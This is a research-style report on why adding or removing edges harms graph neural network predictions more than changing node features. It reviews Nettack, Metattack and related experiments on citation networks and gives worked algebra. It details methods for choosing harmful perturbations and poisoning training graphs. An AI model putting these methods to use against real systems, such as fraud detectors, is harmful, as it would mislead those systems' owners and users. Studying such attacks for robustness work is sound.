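# Why changing edges harms graph neural networks more than changing node features

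## Graph neural networks and the two ways to attack them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. It computes a representation of each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. The usual task is node classification, in which the model receives one large graph and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the labels of the others. The nodes may be proteins in an interaction network, customers of an online shop or scientific papers that cite each other.

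A graph neural network takes node features and edges as input, and an attacker can change either to cause wrong predictions. Many researchers think that adding or removing a few edges does more damage than changing a similar number of feature entries, and they have proposed several explanations.

### Node classification on a citation network

Much of the research uses a citation network called Cora. Each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. The version in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. A paper's features are a list of 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. In the binary form relevant to most attacks, an entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if not. Each paper's label is one of seven topics. Training uses the labels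 of only 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, or about 5% of the network.

Two matrices hold all of this except the labels. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for each paper and a column for each word. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each paper, with a 1 where two papers share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric.

### The graph convolutional network

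The model that most attack studies start from is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced. With two layers it has the form

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. $W^{(0)}$ is a matrix of learned weights that turns each paper's 1,433 word entries into a shorter list of hidden features. $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Every node first receives an edge to itself, so that its own features stay in the mix. Each entry is then divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, self-edge included. For linked nodes $u$ and $v$ this gives

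$$\hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}$$

and for nodes without an edge it gives 0. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ therefore replaces each node's row of numbers with a weighted combination of its own row and its neighbours' rows. A neighbour with many edges of its own counts for less.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A second learned matrix, $W^{(1)}$, converts the hidden features into one score per topic, and the second $\hat{A}$ mixes these scores across neighbours again. Softmax turns each paper's scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so the entry of $Z$ for paper $v$ and topic $c$ is the model's probability that $v$ belongs to $c$. Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent until the labelled papers receive high probabilities for their true topics.

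Because the two-layer model multiplies by $\hat{A}$ twice, its prediction for a paper depends on the features of papers up to two edges away, and no further. Take a chain of three papers, where $a$ has an edge to $b$ and $b$ has an edge to $c$, but $a$ and $c$ do not cite each other. In the first layer, $b$ takes in features from both $a$ and $c$. In the second, $a$ takes in the new representation of $b$, so the prediction for $a$ depends partly on the words in $c$. Counting self-edges, $a$ and $c$ have degree 2 and $b$ has degree 3, so each edge between papers has weight $1/\sqrt{6}$. If we ignore the ReLU, the features of $c$ reach $a$ with weight $1/\sqrt{6} \times 1/\sqrt{6} = 1/6$, compared with 5/12 for the features of $a$ itself.

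Researchers call this repeated exchange along edges message passing, and the GCN is one version of it. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes the common pattern. In each layer, a node aggregates the representations in its neighbourhood, and a learned function then updates the node's own representation. Some GNNs use attention, which replaces the fixed degree weights with learned weights.

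Much of the model's accuracy comes from the edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares a two-layer GCN with a two-layer fully connected network, which uses only the node features. The fully connected network reached an accuracy of 0.56 and the GCN 0.80. An attacker who changes the edges therefore corrupts information that improves the model's accuracy.

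### Edge attacks, feature attacks and the shared budget

An edge attack, also called a structure attack or topology attack, adds or removes edges to cause wrong predictions. A feature attack changes entries in the nodes' feature vectors and leaves the edges alone. On Cora, an edge attack means inventing or deleting citations, and a feature attack means inserting or deleting words.

Which attack is easier in practice can depend on the setting. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which deals only with edge changes, gives the example of a bank's fraud detection system. A fraudster can stage fake transactions, which appear in the graph as edges, but will find it harder to alter a feature such as a user's age. In other settings, features may be easier to change, since anyone can edit the text of their own web page or profile.

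An attacker free to change everything could of course make any model fail, so researchers set a budget, the largest number or size of changes allowed. The best-known version comes from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the paper that introduced the attack algorithm Nettack and tried it with edge changes, with feature changes and with both. Writing $X'$ and $A'$ for the matrices after the attack, they require

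$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta$$

The first sum runs over every word entry of every paper, and the second runs over every pair of papers. All entries are 0 or 1, so each flipped entry adds 1 to the total. The condition $u<v$ counts each pair once, although an undirected edge occupies two cells of the adjacency matrix. Adding or removing one edge or one word therefore uses one unit of the budget. With $\Delta = 5$, an attacker could add three citations and delete two words, or use all five units on citations.

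For a single change on Cora, the attacker can flip the edge status of any of about 3.67 million pairs of papers or change any of about 3.88 million word entries. The formula also lets researchers compare how much harm each kind of change does per unit, although it is debatable whether changing one edge and changing one word are changes of the same size. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same formula eight years later.

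Zügner and colleagues thought an attack needed more than a budget to stay inconspicuous. They also rejected edge changes that would visibly distort the distribution of node degrees, and they let the attacker add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur alongside words already in the paper. They did not restrict deletions this way, because deleting a word creates no odd combinations.

### Homophily and the classification margin

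Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily, and Zhu and colleagues measure it as the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. If eight of a network's ten edges join papers on the same topic, homophily is 0.8. An attacker who adds two edges between papers on different topics lowers it to 8/12, or about 0.67. Removing two same-topic edges instead would lower it to 6/8, or 0.75. A feature attack cannot change homophily, which depends only on edges and true labels.

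For comparison, edges placed at random among seven topics of equal size would give a homophily of about 1/7. Some real networks fall below the random level. Zhu and colleagues mention predator-prey and romantic relationship networks, where links mostly join unlike nodes, a tendency called heterophily.

The classification margin measures damage to a single prediction. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a model gives a paper a probability of 0.6 for its true topic and 0.3 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.3. If an attack shifts these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the margin falls to −0.1 and the model picks the wrong topic. Unlike a count of errors, the margin also shows when an attack weakens a prediction without changing the predicted class. Many attack algorithms search directly for the change that lowers the margin most.

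### The attacker's aim, timing and knowledge

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants wrong predictions for particular nodes, such as one fraudulent account. A global, or untargeted, attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole graph. A targeted attack is direct if the attacker changes the target's own edges or features, and indirect if the attacker can alter only other nodes and must rely on message passing to affect the target. Zügner and colleagues call the indirect form an influencer attack and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account he doesn't control.

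Attacks also differ in when they take place. In a test-time attack, or evasion attack, the model has already learned its weights from clean data, and the attacker alters the graph on which it makes predictions. In a training-time attack, or poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the model learns from it. A training-time attack can do harm in two ways, since the model may learn bad weights and then apply them to a corrupted graph. But it is harder to compute, because the attacker has to predict what weights the model will learn from the altered graph.

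As for what the attacker knows, Ngo and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **White-box:** the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and to the labels.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker has the training data and labels but not the model.
- **Black-box:** the attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels.

The grey-box attacker usually trains a surrogate model to stand in for the unknown victim, finds the changes that would harm the surrogate most, and makes them in the hope that they also harm the victim. Zügner et al. and Zhu et al. both use this method.

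### Training and test nodes in one graph

Research on adversarial attacks developed largely around image classifiers, where the training and test images are separate sets and the model classifies each image on its own. To make a trained classifier mislabel an image, an attacker has to alter that image. Poisoning the training images does not change the test images. This way of thinking about attacks does not carry over to graph neural networks.

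On Cora, the 140 labelled papers and all the papers to be classified belong to the same network. Training uses the complete adjacency and feature matrices, so the test papers take part in message passing throughout, and only their labels are withheld. Machine learning researchers call this transductive learning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* that an attacker can therefore reach every node, whether the attack comes before or after training. An attack before training can disturb the neighbourhoods from which the model learns, the neighbourhoods it will later classify, or both, and a single false citation between a labelled and an unlabelled paper is enough to disturb both.

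If the test nodes belong to the training graph, changing them also changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore considered it unrealistic to assume that the model's weights stay fixed while the graph changes, and they focused mainly on attacks after which the model is retrained. Their argument seems strongest when someone fits a new model to each new graph. A company that trains a model once and then runs it for months on a growing network faces something close to a test-time attack. The literature contains many attacks of both kinds.

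### The claim and three explanations

This report examines the claim that, for the same budget, an edge attack on a GNN does more damage than a feature attack. The claim has had some influence on what researchers study. *FocusedCleaner* (2022), which proposes a way to clean attacked graphs, considers only edge attacks, on the grounds that earlier results had shown them to be more harmful. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) makes the same choice for the same reason.

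Researchers have offered three explanations for why edge changes do more harm. The first is message passing. Information travels along edges, so one well-chosen change can shift a prediction far from where the attacker made it, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). The second, which Zhu and colleagues worked out mathematically, is falling homophily. A GCN relies on neighbours having the same label, and edge attacks link nodes with different labels or separate nodes that share one. Li and colleagues argue instead for a training-test mismatch. The altered edges make the neighbourhoods of training nodes differ from those of test nodes with the same label, so the model learns a rule that does not fit the nodes it has to classify.

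## Direct comparisons of edge and feature attacks

A direct comparison requires running edge and feature attacks on the same model and data, ideally with the same budget. Several groups have made roughly this comparison since 2018, usually while developing a new attack or defence, and they report it in varying detail.

### Nettack with edges only, features only and both

Zügner and colleagues compared direct attacks by the edges-only, features-only and combined versions of Nettack on the largest connected part of Cora-ML, a version of Cora. This part has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. They targeted 40 papers that the model classified correctly before the attack: the 10 with the highest classification margins, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. They repeated the attacks on five random splits of the data and averaged the results.

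Nettack chooses its changes with a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The scores of all papers then reduce to $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $W$ is a single matrix of learned weights. For a target $v$ with original class $c_0$, Nettack tries to raise the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{c \neq c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc_0}$$

The loss is the classification margin with its sign reversed, computed on the raw scores before softmax. When it is positive, the surrogate picks the wrong class. At each step, Nettack finds the best permitted edge change and the best permitted word change, then makes whichever raises the loss more. It repeats this until it has used up the budget. The edges-only and features-only versions consider only one type of change.

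Edge changes raised the surrogate loss more than feature changes did. The combined attack was stronger still and needed only about three changes to cause a misclassification. Zügner and colleagues plot the average loss for each version but give no figures for the gap in the text. At some steps, changing a word feature must have been better than changing any edge, because otherwise the combined attack would have made the same choices as the edges-only attack.

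The form of Nettack's surrogate model suggests that its search is no worse at finding harmful words than harmful edges and, if it favours either, favours words. For fixed weights and edges, the effect of changing one word does not depend on which other words have changed. Picking the most harmful word at each step therefore gives the most harmful set of words, at least while the same class remains the strongest rival. Edges interact, because a new edge changes the target's degree and with it the weights of all the target's other edges, so a step-by-step search can miss the most harmful combination.

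The rules for keeping an attack inconspicuous may, however, weaken feature attacks. The rule limiting which words Nettack can add excludes changes that the attack would otherwise make. In papers on neural networks, the most frequent changes under the rule involved words such as "probabilistic", "Bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they involved words such as "David" and "averages", which hardly occur in that class. Zügner and colleagues report the effect of lifting the rules only for the combined attack, so it is unclear how much a features-only attack would gain.

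The comparison also covers only the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed. For GCNs retrained on the attacked graph, Zügner and colleagues report the combined attack, which changes both edges and features. With a budget equal to the target's degree plus two, it lowered the share of targets classified correctly on Cora-ML from 90% to 1%. One baseline in the same experiment changed only edges. It connected the target to random papers from other classes, without searching for especially harmful ones, and still lowered the share to 61%.

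### Four attack algorithms on a retrained GCN

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared edge and feature changes under four attack algorithms, retraining the GCN after each attack. They used Nettack and two methods from image research. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) follows the gradient of the model's loss, and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA) follows the gradient of its predictions. The fourth algorithm, IG-JSMA, was their own improvement on JSMA.

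Gradients suit graphs badly because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while an edge or a word can only switch between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU. They take its gradient as 0 at the input 0, but raising the input to 1 raises the output by 1. IG-JSMA therefore uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient in small steps from 0 to 1 and so come closer to the effect of the full switch.

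Changing edges worked better than changing features under all four algorithms. Feature changes alone generally did not change the predicted class. Wu and colleagues give neither a success rate nor a budget for the features-only attacks, so the size of the gap is unknown. But the four algorithms score changes differently and presumably make different mistakes, so the gap is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

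Their examples also support this. In one, Nettack could change both the edges and the words of a paper with three edges. It removed one edge, added two and changed no words.

Wu and colleagues propose a defence that gives further evidence. Before training, it deletes every edge between two papers that have no words in common, and it leaves the features unchanged. They tested it on 40 targets from each of two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, after attacks that could change the target's words as well as its edges. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly.

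| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, with defence | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

Deleting edges would probably not have repaired so many predictions if changed words had caused the errors. A generally better classifier is also an unlikely explanation, because the defence changed accuracy on clean data by at most 0.2 percentage points on either network. Added edges therefore seem to have caused the errors for most targets. The remaining errors are harder to interpret. Changed words may have caused some of them, but the defence also keeps any false edge between papers that share a word and cannot restore an edge that the attacker removed.

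Wu and colleagues also undid an attack on one Cora-ML paper with a different change to how the GCN treats edges. After a Nettack attack, the GCN put the paper in the wrong class with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the model learn the weight of each edge during training, starting from the attacked graph, it returned to the correct class with a confidence of 0.912. This result covers only one paper, which they chose because the GCN had originally classified it with the highest confidence.

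### Adding feature changes to Metattack

The experiments described so far attack single targets. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a training-time attack that lowers accuracy over the whole graph. It scores each possible change by its estimated effect on the retrained model. The main experiments change only edges, but an appendix adds a version that can change either an edge or a feature at each step, whichever scores higher.

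They tested the combined attack, which changes both edges and features, on Citeseer, the only network in their study with binary features. The part they used has 2,110 papers, 3,757 edges and a vocabulary of 3,703 words. The edges-only and combined attacks were each allowed about 376 changes, or 10% of the number of edges. The edges-only attack raised the GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 38.6%, and the combined attack raised it to 37.2%. On a Column Network, another message-passing model, the error rate rose from 28.3% to 35.3% with edges only and to 34.2% with both.

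The attacker therefore gained nothing from access to features, and may have done slightly worse with it. The difference may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both models. For the GCN, the intervals are about ±1 percentage point.

Zügner and Günnemann attribute the lower figure to counting edge and feature changes equally toward the attacker's limit. They expect an edge change to have the stronger effect, and they suggest that future work could count the two differently. But equal counting cannot be the full explanation, because an attacker who knew the effect of every change would never do worse with more options. The attacker could ignore the features and make the same edge changes. If the loss is real, the attack must have scored some feature changes above the best available edge changes, even though those feature changes did less harm.

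That could easily happen, because Metattack's scores are gradients, which only estimate the effect of a full switch. This network also has about 7.8 million feature entries and 2.2 million pairs of papers, so an overrated word has many chances to get the highest score. Nettack computes the exact effect of each change on its surrogate. This may be why features helped Nettack's combined attack but not Metattack's, although the two experiments also differ in aim, data and timing.

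Metattack did not test its feature changes against the degree distribution, and Zügner and Günnemann describe no substitute test. So the strict word rule that may have held back Nettack's features-only version does not seem to explain this result. The experiment shows that changing words added nothing to an attack that could already change edges, but without a features-only attack, it does not show how much harm word changes would have done alone.

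### Feature budgets of up to 100

In *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding*, Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz (2022) allowed the feature attacker up to 100 word changes per target. They were testing predictive coding, a training method from neuroscience that adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the errors between layers before it changes the weights. They applied it to a network with the same structure as a GCN and compared it with an ordinary GCN.

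Byiringiro and colleagues used Nettack at test time on Cora, against 40 targets chosen by margin and at random, as in the original Nettack experiments. Edge budgets ran from 1 to 10, and feature budgets were 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 100. They chose the larger feature budgets because they already believed that feature attacks were weaker, so the design isn't neutral, but the two ranges overlap at 1, 5 and 10 changes.

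Small numbers of feature changes had little effect on the GCN. It misclassified about 70% of the targets after 30 feature changes and all of them after 100. When the attacker could change both edges and features, only two changes brought the median margin close to −1, its lowest possible value. Edge changes presumably caused most of this drop, since a few feature changes alone had little effect.

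The statement by Wu and colleagues that feature-only attacks generally fail seems to hold for the small budgets typical of targeted attacks, but these results show that it does not hold for large budgets, at least at test time.

For edges alone, Byiringiro and colleagues show the margins of the 40 targets only as plots, but they give figures for a separate set of 1,000 randomly chosen papers. One attack on these papers was a version of FGSM. Another was Nettack, for which they summarise the results in a single robustness score,

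$$\sum_{q=1}^{5} q\,p_q$$

where $p_q$ is the accuracy after $q$ edge changes. A model that never made a mistake would score 15. The GCN scored 2.05, a figure they took from earlier work by other researchers. If accuracy does not rise as the attacker makes more changes, then accuracy after five changes can be no higher than the weighted average, $2.05/15$, or about 14%. The table sets these figures beside the feature results.

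| Attack on the GCN | Changes per target | Targets still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, edges only | 1 | 73% |
| FGSM, edges only | 3 | 42% |
| FGSM, edges only | 5 | 27% |
| Nettack, edges only | 5 | at most about 14% |
| Nettack, features only | 30 | about 30% |
| Nettack, features only | 100 | 0% |

Nettack thus did more damage with five edge changes than with 30 feature changes. The comparison is rough, because the edge results come from randomly chosen papers and the feature results from the 40 selected ones. A GCN also misclassifies about 19% of Cora's test papers without any attack, and random targets would include some of these. Even among the other 81%, five edge changes would have caused the GCN to misclassify about 83% or more, compared with 70% for 30 feature changes.

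Predictive coding seems to have protected the new model better against feature changes than against edge changes. After 30 feature changes, the new model misclassified fewer than 30% of its targets, compared with about 70% for the GCN. After five FGSM edge changes, the two models were almost level, at 27.3% and 26.9% accuracy. The new model did better against Nettack's edge changes, but its robustness score of 3.26 is only 22% of the maximum. The two models have the same structure but learn their weights differently. Because the experiments used different sets of targets, the results are only weak evidence that the harm from feature changes depends heavily on the learned weights, and the harm from edge changes more on the structure of the network.

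### Do five edges match 100 features?

Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, write that an attacker needs to change 100 node features on average to do as much damage as an attack on five edges. They credit this finding to the Nettack paper and use it partly to justify their choice to attack edges, but they ran no feature attack to check it.

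The text and tables of the Nettack paper contain no such ratio. Its separate results for edges and features are curves of average surrogate loss, from which Zügner and colleagues conclude only that edge changes have the stronger effect. A ratio estimated from these curves would describe the loss of a fixed surrogate on Cora-ML, not a success rate against a retrained GCN.

Wang and colleagues' figure of 20 features per edge may still be roughly right. In the experiments by Byiringiro and colleagues, five edge changes did more damage than 30 feature changes, and 100 feature changes did at least as much damage as five edge changes. Matching five edge changes would therefore take between 30 and 100 feature changes, or 6 to 20 per edge. Both ends of this range depend on comparing different sets of targets, and they apply to one algorithm attacking one kind of model on one citation network.

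Wang and colleagues also apply the figure too broadly when they use it to argue against an earlier black-box attack on continuous features, where the attacker chooses how far to move each entry. The Nettack comparison involved binary features, which record whether a word is present or absent. With continuous features, the number of changed entries is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because 100 tiny changes and 100 large ones are very different attacks.

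### Limits of the shared design

Edge changes did more harm than feature changes on the fixed surrogate in the Nettack paper, on the fixed GCN of Byiringiro and colleagues, and on the GCN that Wu and colleagues retrained. The result therefore does not seem to depend on whether the model learns its weights before or after the attack. But these studies are not fully independent. All of them used some version of Cora and included Nettack among their attacks. They also chose their 40 targets in much the same way, according to how confidently the model classified them.

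Ngo and colleagues argue in their 2026 benchmark that this choice of targets may leave out too many high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack, and so make attacks look stronger than they are. The benchmark covers seven attacks, six datasets and more than 453,000 experiments. Each experiment uses 50 target nodes that the model classifies correctly without an attack: 10 each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, and 10 chosen at random.

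To account for differences in training, they also draw five random splits of each dataset and train the victim three times on each split. They choose the settings of both victim and surrogate by accuracy on clean validation data. They argue that the victim's training and the selection of targets can change results enough to distort the comparison between attacks. One of their baselines uses node degrees and features to choose which nodes' edges to change, without gradients or a surrogate, and does surprisingly well for a method that needs so little computation.

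Including more high-degree targets could either widen or narrow the gap between edges and features. In a GCN, a new edge has less influence on a paper that already has many neighbours, but so does a changed word, because the paper's own words count for less among so many others. The degree results in the Nettack paper don't settle this, because they come from an attack that changed both edges and features and whose budget grew with degree, so a target with 100 edges faced 102 changes. High-degree targets were slightly more resistant to that attack, with 5% still classified correctly above degree 100, compared with 0.3% at degrees 1 to 5.

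A benchmark with fixed budgets and varied targets could measure the gap between edge and feature attacks if it ran edge-only and feature-only attacks on the same targets and reported their success rates. A ranking of attack methods would not show the size of this gap. Suppose one method misleads 60% of targets by changing edges and 15% by changing the same number of features, while another misleads 40% and 10%. The first method ranks higher for both kinds of change, but each method misleads four times as many targets by changing edges. Similarly, high-degree nodes could be harder to attack with both kinds of change while the gap stayed large.

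All of the comparisons above also concern node classification. Some GNNs instead assign one label to a whole graph, and edge attacks may work differently there. Wang and colleagues attacked both kinds of model. They misled GCNs on more than 80% of target papers in citation networks by changing a few edges. They also attacked a model that classifies images represented as graphs, with each node standing for a small patch of the image. With the default limit of 15 edge changes, the attack succeeded on about 60% of these graphs. One of the image datasets averages about 565 edges per graph, so 15 edges is under 3% of the total. The node features in these graphs are the coordinates of the patches. Wang and colleagues did not try changing them, so their results don't show whether the gap found on citation networks also exists when classifying whole graphs.

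These experiments also don't establish why changing edges does more harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that adding or removing an edge affects every feature dimension when a GCN combines a node with its neighbours, whereas changing one feature affects only one dimension. The results of all these studies are consistent with this explanation, but also with one based on the labels of the nodes that the attacker connects.

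## What one changed edge and one changed feature do to a prediction

We can use algebra to test Wu and colleagues' explanation that an edge affects every feature dimension. The calculation is simplest in Nettack's surrogate, the two-layer GCN without a ReLU.

### The two changes in a simplified GCN

In the surrogate's formula for the raw scores, $\hat{A}^2XW$, the matrix $W$ has one column of word weights for each topic. Take a target paper $v$, and subtract the column for its strongest rival topic from the column for its true topic. This gives a list $w$, in which the entry $w_l$ measures how far word $l$ favours the true topic over the rival. Every paper $u$ then has a score of its own, $s_u$, which is the sum of $w_l$ over the words it contains. The target's classification margin, on the raw scores, is a weighted sum of these:

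$$m_v = \sum_u (\hat{A}^2)_{vu}\, s_u$$

Suppose the attacker flips word $l$ in paper $k$. Only $s_k$ changes, so the margin changes by

$$\Delta m_v = \pm(\hat{A}^2)_{vk}\, w_l$$

with a plus sign for an added word and a minus sign for a deleted one. The change enters the sum once, scaled by the weight with which $k$'s features reach the target.

An edge change leaves every paper's own score alone and alters the weights instead. Writing $\hat{A}'$ for the matrix after the attack,

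$$\Delta m_v = \sum_u \left[(\hat{A}'^2)_{vu} - (\hat{A}^2)_{vu}\right] s_u$$

If the attacker links the target to a paper $k$, the whole of $s_k$ enters the sum, including all of $k$'s words. The new edge also raises the target's degree, which reduces the weight of every term already in the sum. With self-edges included in the degrees, one averaging step gives an old neighbour $u$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$ before the attack and $1/\sqrt{(d_v+1)\,d_u}$ after it. The weight of the target's own words falls from $1/d_v$ to $1/(d_v+1)$. The second averaging step also brings in the features of $k$'s neighbours through $k$. Removing an edge removes the neighbour's features and the paths through it, and raises the remaining weights.

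Papers two steps from the target can together affect its prediction more than the new neighbour does. Suppose every paper near the target has degree $d$ after the attack, and the new edge is the only short route between the two neighbourhoods. Then the new neighbour $k$ has a weight of $2/d^2$ in the target's prediction, and each of its $d-2$ other neighbours has a weight of $1/d^2$. Together, $k$ and these neighbours have a weight of $1/d$, the same as the target's own words. With $d=10$, $k$ contributes 0.02 and its other neighbours contribute 0.08. If those neighbours share its topic, as they usually do in a citation network, they add to the harm.

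Wu and colleagues were right that an edge brings in every feature dimension, but the size of the effect also depends on the new neighbour's features. A paper whose words favour the two topics equally has a score near zero, so linking to it only dilutes the existing scores.

### The comparison in NetFense

Hsieh and Li (2021) derived the same two effects in *NetFense* to help the owner of a social network hide a private attribute, such as age, from an outsider's GNN while keeping predictions of other labels accurate. They compared the two formulas to decide whether to alter edges or user profiles, and concluded that changing edges is more effective because an edge change affects the network more widely.

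Changing an edge can affect more nodes than flipping a word, but it does not follow that it does more harm. A flipped word at node $k$ reaches every node within two edges of $k$. A change to the edge between $k$ and $m$ reaches every node within two edges of either end, which is the same set that two flipped words, one at each end, would reach. For nodes at the outer limit of this set, the edge change alters the weights only slightly. If the attacker wants to mislead a single target, only the size of the change at that target matters, and that depends on $s_k$ and $w_l$, whose values the formulas do not specify. If one word had as much weight as all the words in a typical paper combined, flipping it could do as much harm as adding an edge.

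Hsieh and Li also ran the comparison on Citeseer, with up to 20 changes per target. They treated one word feature as the private attribute and tried to reduce its classification margin to zero. Edge changes lowered the margin, but feature changes left it nearly unchanged. This result supports their choice to change edges, but it doesn't show that width is the reason edges work better.

### Three edges or sixty words

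In a simplified example, a single averaging step gives every paper equal weight. The target and its two neighbours each contain 20 words worth 0.05 each, so each paper scores +1 and the average is 1. The attacker then links the target to papers that score −1.

| Papers linked | Sum of scores | Papers in the average | Average | Word flips needed for the same further drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
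| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Adding three edges reduces the margin to zero. The first edge lowers it by 0.25 through dilution, because the three original papers now make up three quarters of the average instead of all of it. The new paper's own score lowers it by another 0.25.

Flipping one word in the target lowers the target's score by 0.05 and the average by a third of that, about 0.017, so erasing the margin this way takes 60 flips. The target has only 20 words to delete, so the other 40 flips must add words that count against the true topic. Words in the two neighbours have the same weight as the target's, so deleting all 60 words in the three papers would also erase the margin.

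Removing an edge changes nothing here, because the remaining papers still average 1. The difference is less clear-cut in a real GCN, but adding an edge still has a far stronger effect than removing one. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN, fixed its weights and tried every possible single-edge change at each node. This search finds the most effective single change, so the result doesn't depend on how good an attack algorithm is.

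Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) make the closest comparison for single words in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. They attacked 40 correctly classified papers per network with an algorithm that ranks words by the product derived above, a propagation weight times a word weight.

| Change at the target | Predictions changed, Cora | Predictions changed, Citeseer |
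|---|---|---|
| One edge added | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| One edge removed | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| One word flipped | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Five words flipped | 23.0% | 19.5% |

The rows for edges and words come from different targets and differently trained GCNs, and Chen and colleagues counted any change of predicted class, including changes to papers the GCN had already misclassified. The gap between one added edge and five flipped words is too large for these differences to explain easily. On Cora, flipping a word had about the same effect as removing an edge, so the advantage of edge attacks seems to come almost entirely from additions, at least when the attacker makes one change. Chen and colleagues also found that allowing both additions and removals changed no more predictions than allowing additions alone.

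### When words become stronger

In the example, adding one edge has the same effect as flipping 20 words because the linked paper's score is 20 times the size of the change from flipping one word. More generally, suppose the average covers $n$ papers with score $s$, and the attacker can either link papers with score $-r$ or flip words that each lower a score by $w$. Erasing the margin takes $ns/r$ edges or $ns/w$ words, so one edge has the same effect as $r/w$ words. The next table varies the example.

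| Variation | Edges needed | Word flips needed | Words per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 words per paper, worth 0.25 each | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 words per paper, worth 0.05 each | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Linked papers score −0.5 | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| Target has nine neighbours | 10 | 200 | 20 |

A model that relies on a few decisive words is therefore much easier to mislead by changing features. So is a model for short texts, where an edge brings in fewer words. Changing edges also loses much of its advantage if the attacker finds only mildly unfavourable papers to link.

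With real-valued features, if changing an entry by one unit shifts the margin by 0.05, the attacker can erase the margin by moving one entry by 60 units or by moving each of Cora's 1,433 entries by 0.042 in the harmful direction. Either attack has the same effect as changing three edges.

Mafi and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora by spreading small changes across the features of all papers at once. The changes added up to a Euclidean distance of 10, the same as flipping 100 words. A typical paper's feature vector moved by only about 0.19, compared with 1 for a single flipped word, yet the GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 16.0%. An attacker could not make such small changes to binary word features. But where features are measurements that can be shifted by small amounts, the advantage of attacking edges over features could be far smaller than on citation networks, depending on how the budget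 measures the two kinds of change.

### The role of node degree

With a plain average, high degree weakens both attacks in the same proportion, as the last row of the table shows. In a GCN the proportions differ, because the weights depend on the degrees at both ends of an edge. In one averaging step, the target's own words have weight $1/d_v$ and a new neighbour has weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_k}$, where both degrees include the new edge. The neighbour's weight is therefore $\sqrt{d_v/d_k}$ times that of the target's own words. If the target has degree 12 and the linked paper has degree 3, this factor is 2, so matching the effect of one new edge takes changes to twice as many of the target's own words as it would if the degrees were equal. High degree protects the target against both attacks, but more against changes to its own words.

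Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack on the same weight. They score each possible new edge between a target $u$ and another node $v$ by its "noise",

$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}$$

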